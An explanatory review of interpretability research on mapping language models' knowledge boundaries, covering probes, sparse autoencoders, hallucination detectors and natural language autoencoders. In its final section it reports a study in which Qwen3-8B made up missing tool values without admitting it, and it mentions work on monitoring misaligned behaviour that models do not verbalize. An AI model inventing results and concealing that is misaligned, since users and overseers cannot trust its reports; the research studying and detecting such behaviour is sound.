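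Even the current year seems to have no single representation inside a model. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues compared the year a model states when asked with the year implied by its verb tense. They found the implied year by giving the model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and taking the first year for which it preferred "is" or "will" to "was". Across 13 base models, the implied year was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. A system prompt that set a different year changed the stated year 94.6% of the time but the implied year only 1.7% of the time. In OLMo2-7B, one direction at the year's last token controlled the tense, but no consistent mechanism controlled the stated year.

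A model can also correctly recall a fact that is no longer true. Llama 2 named Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a fact had changed since a model's cutoff. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 in six models, while existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error stayed near chance (0.5). When two models with different cutoffs were given the same question, the probe's score was nearly always higher for the model whose training ended before the change.

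A model can't have stored an event that happened after its training data ended, so the probe must rely on indirect evidence, perhaps how often a post changes hands or how long the last known holder had served. The probe could still help warn that an answer is out of date. But in ordinary use, the signal was too weak to affect the answer. Elbadry and colleagues had to amplify it before the model changed which names it favored.

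### Skills and the form of the question

A model can also fail because the input looks unlike its training text. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to measure this mismatch. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple stories without typing errors, then added errors to new stories. When every word contained an error, the hidden states at layer 6 activated nearly 30% more autoencoder features than they did for clean text.

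They combined this effect with the autoencoder's reconstruction error in an "energy score",

E(x) = ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / s + Σ aᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the typical reconstruction error, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature fires on training text. A feature that fires half the time adds nothing, since log 1 is zero. A feature that fires 1% of the time adds about 4.6 for each unit of activation. High scores therefore mark text that is hard to describe with the usual features.

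This measures how unusual an input is, not whether the model knows the answer. On a broad academic test, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions contained a typo, even though the facts in its weights had not changed. A question about Einstein with typos could score as more unusual than a well-written question about a person who doesn't exist.

Suresh and colleagues used the signal to change Llama's behavior by fine-tuning it so that its features on error-filled speech transcripts looked more like its features on clean text. Accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but accuracy on clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from Llama getting better at the task in general, rather than from fixing a problem specific to unusual text.

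*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied whether hidden states encode what a request requires. Each request had three labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something, as booking a flight does. "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" meets none of these conditions, whereas a question about Cristiano Ronaldo's current club needs outside information.

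Linear probes in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests, compared with 86.0% for the best classifier that used only the text. When the wording was deliberately misleading, the probes fell to about 60% and the text classifiers to below 40%. When the models assigned the labels themselves after seeing four examples, they got all three right only 54% to 69% of the time. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information to choose tools, so there is no evidence that it affects behavior. The labels also describe only the task and are the same for every model, so they don't mark any particular model's knowledge boundary.

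*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a boundary by labeling each task by whether the model could do it without a tool. The tasks covered calculation, factual knowledge and step-by-step procedures such as tracing a program. In each of six models, a single linear probe predicted the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC remained at 0.83 or above within each level of difficulty, so the probe wasn't simply separating easy tasks from hard ones.

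The models called tools far too often. Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose an opening sentence for each reply, instructing the model either to solve the task directly or to use a tool. Tool calls fell by 38% on average, and accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. Accuracy dropped by nearly 10 points for Llama 3.1 8B but rose by 5 for Llama 3.3 70B. In this setup, an external program used the probe's signal to change the models' behavior. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also found that models often fail to act on an internal judgment that they need a tool.

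### A general signal or many local ones

Sun and colleagues' probe might have found a general signal that the model lacks what it needs, whether for facts, sums or programs. Or it might have added up several unrelated signals. Suppose one number in the hidden state rises for unfamiliar names and another rises for hard sums. A probe trained only on names would use the first number and do no better than chance on sums. A probe trained on both could add the two numbers and work well on both, which would make it look general. But it would fail on chemistry if difficulty there appeared in a third number.

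If there is a general signal, a probe trained on names alone should work on sums and chemistry. If there are only local signals, that probe should fail on both, and a probe trained on a mixture should work only for the kinds of task in the mixture. The results of Sun and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities, because they trained their main probe on all three categories and their transfer test kept training and test tasks within the same category. The probe also read every layer at once, which gave it many ways to combine different signals.

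*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It trained probes on three kinds of unanswerable question in six models with 8 to 31 billion weights. The three kinds were math problems missing a necessary quantity, questions about a passage that didn't contain the answer, and questions that nobody can answer.

| Training questions | Test questions | AUROC |
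|---|---|---|
| Math with a missing quantity | A different set of the same kind | 0.77–0.97 |
| Passage without the answer | A different set of the same kind | 0.77–0.90 |
| Nobody can answer | Math with a missing quantity | 0.46–0.57 |
| Nobody can answer, wording cues removed | Math with a missing quantity, wording cues removed | 0.53–0.80 |

The third row is weaker evidence for local signals than it appears. The questions that nobody can answer came from a different source than the answerable ones, so a probe could separate the two by their style. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that the wording could predict, transfer improved in all six models and reached 0.77 to 0.80 in three. Transfer between math and passages also varied greatly with the choice of layer. The researchers conclude that signals transfer within one kind of missing information, but leave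 open whether different kinds have separate signals.

These results also show that transfer can be narrow. When a conversation revealed the details of a task one message at a time, probes trained on single questions performed at or below chance in the later layers of most models. The experiments tested whether a prompt contained enough information or a question had an answer, so they provide only indirect evidence about facts missing from a model's weights.

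Other work on correctness mostly favors local signals, which fits how poorly many probes transfer from trivia to word problems. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that a probe trained on common misconceptions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on a different set of answers, while a probe trained on that set reached 0.99. The two probes' directions were almost at right angles. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable transfer of confidence information between factual recall, logic and mathematics. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe for verifying answers transferred well from an inference task to trivia (0.90 on wrong answers) but poorly from trivia to the inference task (0.57).

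Poor transfer between subjects doesn't rule out a shared component, because a probe trained on one subject may pick up clues that work only there. *The Confidence Manifold* reports that training on several datasets together raised transfer to science and common-sense questions by 23 to 42 points in three models. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that the kinds of probe input that work best within one domain are not the ones that transfer best. Researchers who choose a probe by its score in the domain it was trained on may therefore miss any component that domains share.

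Right angles between directions are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, are usually close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.016. Choo and colleagues found values of 0.03 or less between the directions for their three labels in that model, and they caution that this doesn't establish that the labels are independent.

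Even a signal that transfers may not be about knowledge. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separated whether an answer was correct from whether the model would judge it correct. Across four models, the direction for the model's judgment kept its meaning in all eight transfers between math problems and questions about films, while the direction for actual correctness did not and often reversed.

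The evidence fits a mixture of one boundary and many better than it fits either alone. Models seem to have many local signals, each tied to a subject, a skill or a form of question, and a shared component that is closer to a general judgment about an answer than to a record of what the weights contain. Even a shared signal might need a different threshold in each domain. For two of the models that Kamiński and colleagues tested, a probe with a single threshold flagged 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the questions with passages, although it usually ranked items within each set better than chance. The researchers did not steer the models along any of these directions, so their results can't show whether one signal drives abstention in all these cases.

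## How complete are the published feature analyses?

If a model has many local signals about what it knows, a complete list of its features would be very long. The published lists are far from complete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in a dictionary of about 34 million features.

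### Which concepts get a feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on hidden states from Sonnet's middle layer. To check whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active at the last token. Sonnet then wrote a description of what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

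A borough could fail this test even if the dictionary contained a feature for it, because the feature might have ranked sixth or Sonnet might have described it badly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B that recognized Italian items almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99) but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The 60% may therefore be somewhat too low. But the larger dictionaries covered more concepts than the smaller ones, so real gaps must account for much of the shortfall.

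Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues measured this for 100 to 200 one-word names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

where a live feature is one that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in that sample, which left about 12 million live ones. A city that the training text mentions once per million tokens would probably have a feature in this dictionary, and one that it mentions once per billion tokens probably would not.

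By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to include a concept mentioned once per billion tokens. If learning each concept takes a fixed number of examples, the amount of training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the amount of computation grows with the product of the two. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would therefore take about 83 times as much training data and about 7,000 times as much computation, assuming the share of dead features stayed the same.

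Even a dictionary of a billion features would miss many of the names near a model's knowledge boundary. A minor official who appears 10 times in a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens has a frequency of one in a trillion. If the rule still held at that scale, which nobody has tested, a dictionary would need a trillion live features to have an even chance of including one for that person.

### Why a missing feature does not show missing knowledge

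Sonnet could name the boroughs that had no feature, so it did not need a separate feature for each one. Templeton and colleagues point out that several features can together identify a concept that none of them represents alone. In their example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York state would be enough to specify New York City. Features for London, the Thames and the history of timekeeping could likewise identify Greenwich.

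A list of concept features can overstate what a model can answer as well as understate it. For example, a model with a feature for a borough may be unable to name the leader of the borough's council.

The frequency rule also has two possible explanations, because the autoencoders were trained on text that closely resembled Sonnet's own training text. A rare element might lack a feature because Sonnet represents it only weakly, or because the autoencoder had too few examples to learn a feature that Sonnet does have. The missing feature would be evidence about Sonnet's knowledge only in the first case.

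These gaps matter less for a general signal of familiarity. The entity features Ferrando and colleagues found respond to thousands of different names, so they fire often enough for a fairly small dictionary to include them. A local signal, such as one that tracked only whether a model could answer questions on Baltic shipping law, would fire much less often and be easier to miss.

### What the autoencoder does not reconstruct

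Apart from missing concepts, a dictionary also fails to reproduce part of each hidden state. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained,

share explained = 1 − Σ‖x − SAE(x)‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average hidden state and the sums run over many tokens. For each of the three Sonnet dictionaries, this share was at least 65%, so as much as 35% of the variation could be missing.

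The share of variance an autoencoder explains doesn't measure how much of a knowledge signal it preserves. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar names differ along a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance. An autoencoder could explain 99% of the variance and still miss that difference entirely, while one that explained only 65% might capture it. Training favors large or common patterns, so it can miss a useful signal that is small and rare.

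*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the error, meaning the part the analyses miss, is significant and shows no sign of disappearing. The team adds that nobody knows how small the error would have to be for a dictionary to support a given use.

Templeton and colleagues list further gaps. They studied one layer, but a model may spread a single feature over several. Their training penalty made the autoencoders systematically underestimate how active features were. The autoencoders' training text also contained no conversations in the user-and-assistant format. This could matter for abstention, because Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name Michael Batkin's sport only when the question came in that format. Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the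 features, even in the layer they studied. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training the model did.

Attribution graphs have a similar coverage problem. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure does not estimate what share of ordinary requests the method could explain.

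### Two dictionaries for the same model

A map built from features would also need those features to reappear when someone trains a new dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training dictionaries for the same model on different amounts of data. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstructed hidden state. The study paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as recovered if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

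The table compares dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders limit the number of active features in different ways.

| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, recovered | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

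Having the same partner in both pairings is weak evidence of a match. In one moderately similar pair, one feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. Under the stricter test, more than half the features failed to reappear even with 50 million tokens. Yet the smaller dictionaries reconstructed hidden states almost as well as the largest one, so two dictionaries can both reconstruct well without having found the same features.

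The experiment varied the amount of data but apparently kept the same initial weights, since two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries. Runs with different initial weights might agree even less. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random seeds, and the autoencoders learned substantially different features.

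One likely reason is that many dictionaries can describe the same hidden states about equally well, just as a surveyor can give the same position in a field as steps north and east or as steps northeast and northwest. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as both amounts grow, but only if certain conditions hold. Two of the conditions are that a single best set of features exists and that training finds it, and more data doesn't guarantee either.

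The instability may mainly affect unimportant features. Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the features that change with the seed carry little information and fall into groups that cover the same few dimensions with every seed. In that case, two dictionaries could divide up the same information differently without losing much of it. This might help explain why a direction averaged over many names captured more of Gemma 2 2B's familiarity signal than the published feature did.

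Ferrando and colleagues found entity features in three different models, so the signal is unlikely to be an artifact of one dictionary. But researchers who rely on one numbered feature should still check whether a second dictionary for the same model contains it.

### Features compared with plain probes

Features would be worth these difficulties if they detected things better than simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They used hidden states from Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of ordinary classifier directly on the hidden states and compared them with classifiers trained on only the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

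For each task, the researchers chose the classifier that did best on validation data and scored it on new test data. They did this once with only ordinary classifiers and once with feature-based ones added. When the feature-based classifiers were included, one of them did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly. Features did not help on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

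Plain probes usually did better than features on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data. Researchers had hoped that features would generalize better, because a feature for a concept should ignore incidental details. In one task, a feature for living rooms recognized English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French versions of the sentences, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A feature that marks unfamiliar names in English text might likewise fail to do so in Polish.

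Features can also appear to have an advantage because the comparison is weak. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues gave the feature-based classifier each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. On 20% of those tasks, it beat ordinary probes that used only the last token. That share fell to 9% when they added an ordinary probe that also used the whole prompt.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Feature-based classifiers generalized worse than linear probes to new kinds of prompt, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

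None of these tasks concerned what the model itself knew, since the labels described the text and were the same for every model. The closest comparison is Vicentino's in Qwen3.6-27B, where the best feature separated known from unknown entities about as well as a simple probe. Features can still help researchers find signals they hadn't thought to look for. Google DeepMind's team rates autoencoders highly for this and cites the discovery of features for known and unknown entities as an example. Once researchers know what they are looking for, the team recommends building a labeled dataset instead.

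### A detector built from features

One later detector seems to contradict these negative results. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, used dictionaries of 131,072 features per layer to detect false answers from Gemma 2 9B. They began by measuring how far the feature activations for an answer lay from the average for correct answers,

E(x) = ‖a(x) − μ‖²

where a(x) is the list of activations and μ is that average. The difference in E between false and correct answers stayed near zero in the early layers, began to climb at layer 23 and was about 20 times as large by layer 35.

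Within those 13 layers, they scored each feature by how much it favored the wrong answer over the correct one:

C = (feature's push toward the wrong answer) − (feature's push toward the correct answer)

If a feature adds 3 to the output score of a wrong name and 1 to that of the right name, C is 2. The researchers kept the 100 features with the largest average scores and trained a linear classifier on them, using 1,440 labeled examples from HaluEval, a collection of true and false answers. They tested it on 360 other HaluEval examples and on 4,000 from TriviaQA, which was not used in training.

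The table gives the AUROC of their detector and four of the eight methods they compared it with.

| Detector | What it reads | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 100 features | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| HaloScope | Hidden states | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier) | Hidden states | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | Differences in meaning among sampled answers | 0.63 | 0.72 |
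| SelfCheckGPT | Consistency among sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The lead over HaloScope is 8.5 points on HaluEval but only 1.5 on TriviaQA, so most of the advantage does not carry over to new questions. The comparison also omits the most important baseline, a linear probe trained on the original hidden states from the same 13 layers and the same examples. Without this baseline, the gain could come from a good choice of layers or from the labels rather than from the features.

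The paper reports AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.85 on HaluEval in different places for what appears to be the same version of the detector, with 420 features from all 42 layers. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore hard to interpret.

Chen and colleagues also describe four features that each seem to mark a particular kind of error. One is active when the model wrongly gives the year 1993, and another when it confuses pairs such as Tesla and Edison. For three of the four, the ten examples that activated the feature most strongly were all hallucinations. The researchers had selected the features partly for being most active on hallucinations, which makes this result less impressive. Still, these features might distinguish a wrong year from a confused name, which a probe's single score would not do.

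### Which models and questions the studies cover

The table summarizes the main evidence from features and circuits, with probes for comparison.

| Evidence | Models | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Features for known and unknown entities | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.6-27B | Mainly players, films, cities and songs |
| Circuit for abstention | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A few questions about named people |
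| Feature-based error detector | Gemma 2 9B | Short factual answers |
| Search for features of individual concepts | Claude 3 Sonnet | Boroughs, elements, cities, animals and foods |
| Probes for correctness | Mostly open models with up to 70 billion weights | Trivia, dates, math, code and some long answers |

The feature studies cover a much narrower range of models and questions than the probe studies. They include no systematic test of chemistry, law, local history or practical procedures, and little on languages other than English. The two Claude models date from 2024. Anthropic has since published work on the hidden states of newer models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used these autoencoders, but the audit looked for unsafe behavior.

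None of these studies maps the knowledge limits of a single model, frontier or small, across many subjects. Such a map would need to predict which questions the model can answer in each subject, and a tester would need to check those predictions against the model's answers. Finding a feature for unfamiliar names is only a small part of that work.

### Two teams turn away from complete accounts

The two company teams behind much of this research no longer treat a complete account of a model as their main goal. In a December 2025 statement, Google DeepMind's team said it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems with a measurable practical result. The team had spent much of 2024 on autoencoders, judging them by how well they balanced reconstruction against the number of active features. It concluded that it had learned far more from tests on concrete tasks, such as whether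 feature-based classifiers generalize better.

Besides the reconstruction error, the team gave other reasons for doubting that a complete account is close. Models can compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes the effects of interventions hard to interpret. Current systems also write long chains of reasoning and call outside tools, so one pass through the network is only a small part of what they do. The team doesn't rule out complete reverse-engineering, but regards it as one of several approaches that might work.

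A year later, Anthropic's team announced a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had previously aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it had shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research that describes model cognition at different levels of detail. One reason was that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team now concentrates on monitoring for misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

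These changes make it less likely that either team will soon publish a near-complete dictionary for a frontier model. They matter less for a map of knowledge limits, which doesn't require such a dictionary. It is easy to test whether a model can answer a question, so checking a map's predictions would give the kind of concrete feedback that Google DeepMind's team recommends. But neither team lists such a map among its priorities, and Anthropic's new focus is on misaligned behavior, not gaps in factual knowledge.

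Some researchers are more optimistic about complete accounts. Cammarata, who works at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are understandable, so researchers don't need to train a dictionary to untangle them. In an early image-recognition network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense on their own. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them did. Cammarata reports that most neurons can now be understood even in models with trillions of weights, but presents the broader argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the gaps in current dictionaries come from the dictionary method and wouldn't prevent mapping. Researchers would still have to find which combinations of neurons let a model recall a particular fact, and check the result against the model's answers.

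## How could the boundary be mapped with interpretability tools?

Researchers have separately tried most of the steps needed to map a model's knowledge boundary. The steps could fit together as follows.

1. Choose a grid. Each cell combines a kind of subject (such as rivers, judges or enzymes), a relation (such as length, birthplace or function), a language and a period. Include obscure subjects, and ask about several relations for each subject, so that familiarity with a name can't pass for knowledge of a fact.
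2. Find out what the model can answer. Ask a sample of questions from each cell many times in several wordings, grade the answers against a trusted source, and keep the middle cases.
3. If the training text is available, check whether each fact was in it and how often.
4. Record hidden states at several layers, at the last token of the subject's name and the last token of the question.
5. Train probes on some of the cells, and look for features that might explain what the probes respond to.
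6. Steer the model along the directions found, keeping to natural strengths, and compare the effect with that of random directions.
7. Test the probes on whole subjects, relations and languages that played no part in training. Compare them with a classifier that reads only the question's text.
8. Report each cell as inside the boundary, outside it or uncertain.

Only repeated questioning establishes where the boundary is. Probes extend the result to questions nobody has asked, and features and steering help explain what the probes detect.

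Many cells will belong in the uncertain category. For example, the model correctly gave the birthplace of Ilse Marn, an invented composer, in 26 of 40 answers. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.50 to 0.80, so 40 answers can't settle whether the question passes a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. A cell should also count as uncertain if different wordings give different results, or if the probe failed on similar held-out cells.

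### Letting a program choose the questions

A fixed list of questions covers only what its writers thought to ask. Two methods from 2026 have a program choose the questions instead. Neither reads hidden states, so both could also be useful to people who can't see a model's weights.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, keep asking a model for statements about a topic until it has little new to add. The best of their four strategies splits the topic into a tree of subtopics and questions the model about each of the smallest ones, which pushes it past the generic points it would otherwise repeat. Questioning stops when any of these conditions holds:

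- the collection grew by less than 1% in the last round;
- less than 10% of the last round's statements were new;
- fewer than three statements were new;
- the program has reached 15 rounds.

If the collection holds 500 statements and the next round produces 40, of which 4 are new, the collection has grown by 0.8% and the program stops.

To count new statements, the program must recognize old ones that have been reworded. It merges two statements if their numerical representations have a cosine similarity above 0.92, and a second language model decides when the similarity is between 0.70 and 0.92. The second model then removes vague remarks and fragments. Larger Llama 3.1 models produced more distinct statements than smaller ones. Models specialized for one field started with higher accuracy but declined quickly as questioning continued.

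"Accuracy" here means the share of distinct statements that pass the final filter. Yang and colleagues say the filter excludes hallucinations, but its stated criteria require only that a statement be a definite piece of knowledge about the topic, so a false date could pass. A mapper would have to check the facts separately. The method also collects only statements the model happens to produce, so it supplies few of the failures needed to train a probe. Yang and colleagues describe the result as dependent on the procedure rather than as a fixed property of the model.

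Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, look for questions on both sides of the boundary. Their questioner learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the entropy of the target model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words:

reward = |entropy of previous answer − entropy of current answer|

An answer counts as inside the boundary if its entropy is below a threshold. The tests used three small chat models with 6 or 7 billion weights. On three existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, this rule scored an average of 67% to 70% across the two kinds of question, compared with 62% to 63% for the best alternative on each set.

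The reward is larger for bigger jumps in entropy, so moving from a hopeless question to a trivial one scores higher than moving between two borderline ones. A bigger problem is that entropy measures confidence, so the rule would place a question inside the boundary if the model gave a confident wrong answer. Entropy could help decide which question to ask next, but the label still has to come from grading the answer.

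### Checking what the model saw in training

A model can answer wrongly because a fact was missing from its training text or because it failed to recall a fact that was there, and the two errors can look identical. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a four-category scheme to separate these cases in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training text.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
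|---|---|---|
| Fact in the training text | Recall | Fact lost, or stored but not retrieved |
| Fact not in the training text | Inference or a guess | Nothing to recall |

For a map, the top right category matters most, because better wording or steering might recover some of those facts.

Ye and colleagues searched the training text for exact matches to entity names and had another model write four-option questions from passages mentioning those entities. They compared frequently mentioned entities with ones that appear exactly once. For facts the models couldn't have seen, they used events after March 25, 2025, and dropped any question that one of the three OLMo 2 models answered correctly even once in 11 attempts without seeing the options.

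| | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, common entities | 87% | 92% |
| Accuracy, entities seen once | 54% | 68% |
| Accuracy, events after training | 33–34% | 44% |
| Judging its own answers, seen facts | 28–34% | 80–84% |
| Judging its own answers, events after training | 61–66% | 53–55% |

Exposure clearly matters, but the third row shows a problem with multiple choice. The models had failed all of these questions without options, yet got up to 44% right with them, well above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the options must contain clues. If the smaller model can use such clues to guess a third of the answers about rare entities that it can't recall, then it actually recalls only about 30% of them, despite scoring 54%. Open-ended questions would give cleaner labels.

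The last two rows show why anyone mapping the boundary can't rely on a model's own verdicts about its answers. The larger model judged its answers well on facts from its training text but barely better than chance on later events. The smaller model's scores are close to the share of its answers that were wrong (24% to 30% on seen facts and about 66% on later events). A model that called nearly every answer wrong would score like this, so a misplaced threshold seems a better explanation than the overconfidence Ye and colleagues describe.

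In the study's best-known result, a linear probe scored 84% on entities seen once, while the smaller model answered only 54% of those questions correctly. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model holds rare facts it fails to express. They acknowledge that the two figures measure different things and rely on the relative ranks of the conditions instead, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the probe score measures how well hidden states separate correct from incorrect answers, not how many facts the model stores. If a model stored 54 of 100 facts and nothing about the other 46, a probe could still separate the two groups perfectly.

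Exact matching also misses facts that a text states under another name. When a model's training data isn't public, only its developer can run such a search.

### What the map would miss

Suppose a model can answer 600 of 1,000 questions. On 300 of the rest, it would produce unassociated hallucinations, and on the other 100 it would produce associated ones, which draw on a strong link to the subject. A probe could flag some questions as outside the boundary. As in the experiments of Cheang and colleagues, it would be much better at catching the unassociated hallucinations than the associated ones.

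| Kind of question | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 600 | 10% | 60 | 540 |
| Unassociated hallucination | 300 | 85% | 255 | 45 |
| Associated hallucination | 100 | 25% | 25 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 340 | 660 |

Without the probe, 40% of the answers would be wrong. Among the 660 questions the probe doesn't flag, 120 answers (18%) are wrong. Making the model abstain on every flagged question would therefore more than halve the error rate, but would also lose 60 correct answers.

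However, most of the remaining errors are associated hallucinations, whose share has risen from a quarter of all errors to 63% (75 of 120). Checks based on the model's confidence tend to miss these errors, so adding such a check might not help much.

The 18% error rate among unflagged questions also depends on the mix of questions. If the same probe were run on 600 known questions, 100 unassociated errors and 300 associated ones, as might happen with questions about well-known people, it would leave 780 questions unflagged, and 240 of them (31%) would be wrong. Grading a random sample of unflagged questions from each region would therefore be safer than applying one error rate to the whole map. A sample of 100 would estimate a rate of 18% to within about 7 percentage points.

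### Translating hidden states into text

A probe gives a score but no description of what it has detected. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce a description in words. They consist of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training reduces the error

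‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the hidden state, V(h) the verbalizer's text and R the reconstructor. The two networks first learn from summaries that another model wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. The verbalizer then learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for text that allows a closer reconstruction. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in hidden states.

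The reward depends only on how close the rebuilt state is to the original, so it doesn't penalize a false detail if the rebuilt state comes out about as close. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than specific ones, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at neighboring tokens.

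This weakness is a problem for mapping knowledge. When a question asks where a cyclist was born, we already know the theme. The specific detail is the town, which is the kind of information the verbalizer reports least reliably. The town it names might also not come from the hidden state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the verbalizer shares the original model's prior expectations because both start from the same base model. If the original model associates Obama with Chicago, the verbalizer probably does too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another common objection, that a verbalizer may simply reproduce the text the model was reading.

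Other groups are trying to reduce the invented details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one network to turn the hidden state into text without seeing any question, and another to answer questions from that text alone. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model penalize false claims. Applying the penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague, but applying it only in a short final phase made the checkable claims more accurate with little loss of detail.

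Verbalizers may be better at describing the signal than at supplying the fact. A description such as "inventing a plausible town" would help explain why a probe had flagged a question. Bazzani and Mossing tested something similar with Qwen3-8B. They gave it 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it reliably made up the missing value without admitting it. A judge then looked for signs of invention in the verbalizer's text, such as a reference to "mock license records". The judge found such signs, and raised false alarms on only about 1% of transcripts without fabrication. But the results varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the method. The test also involved values the tool should have returned, rather than facts the model might have stored.

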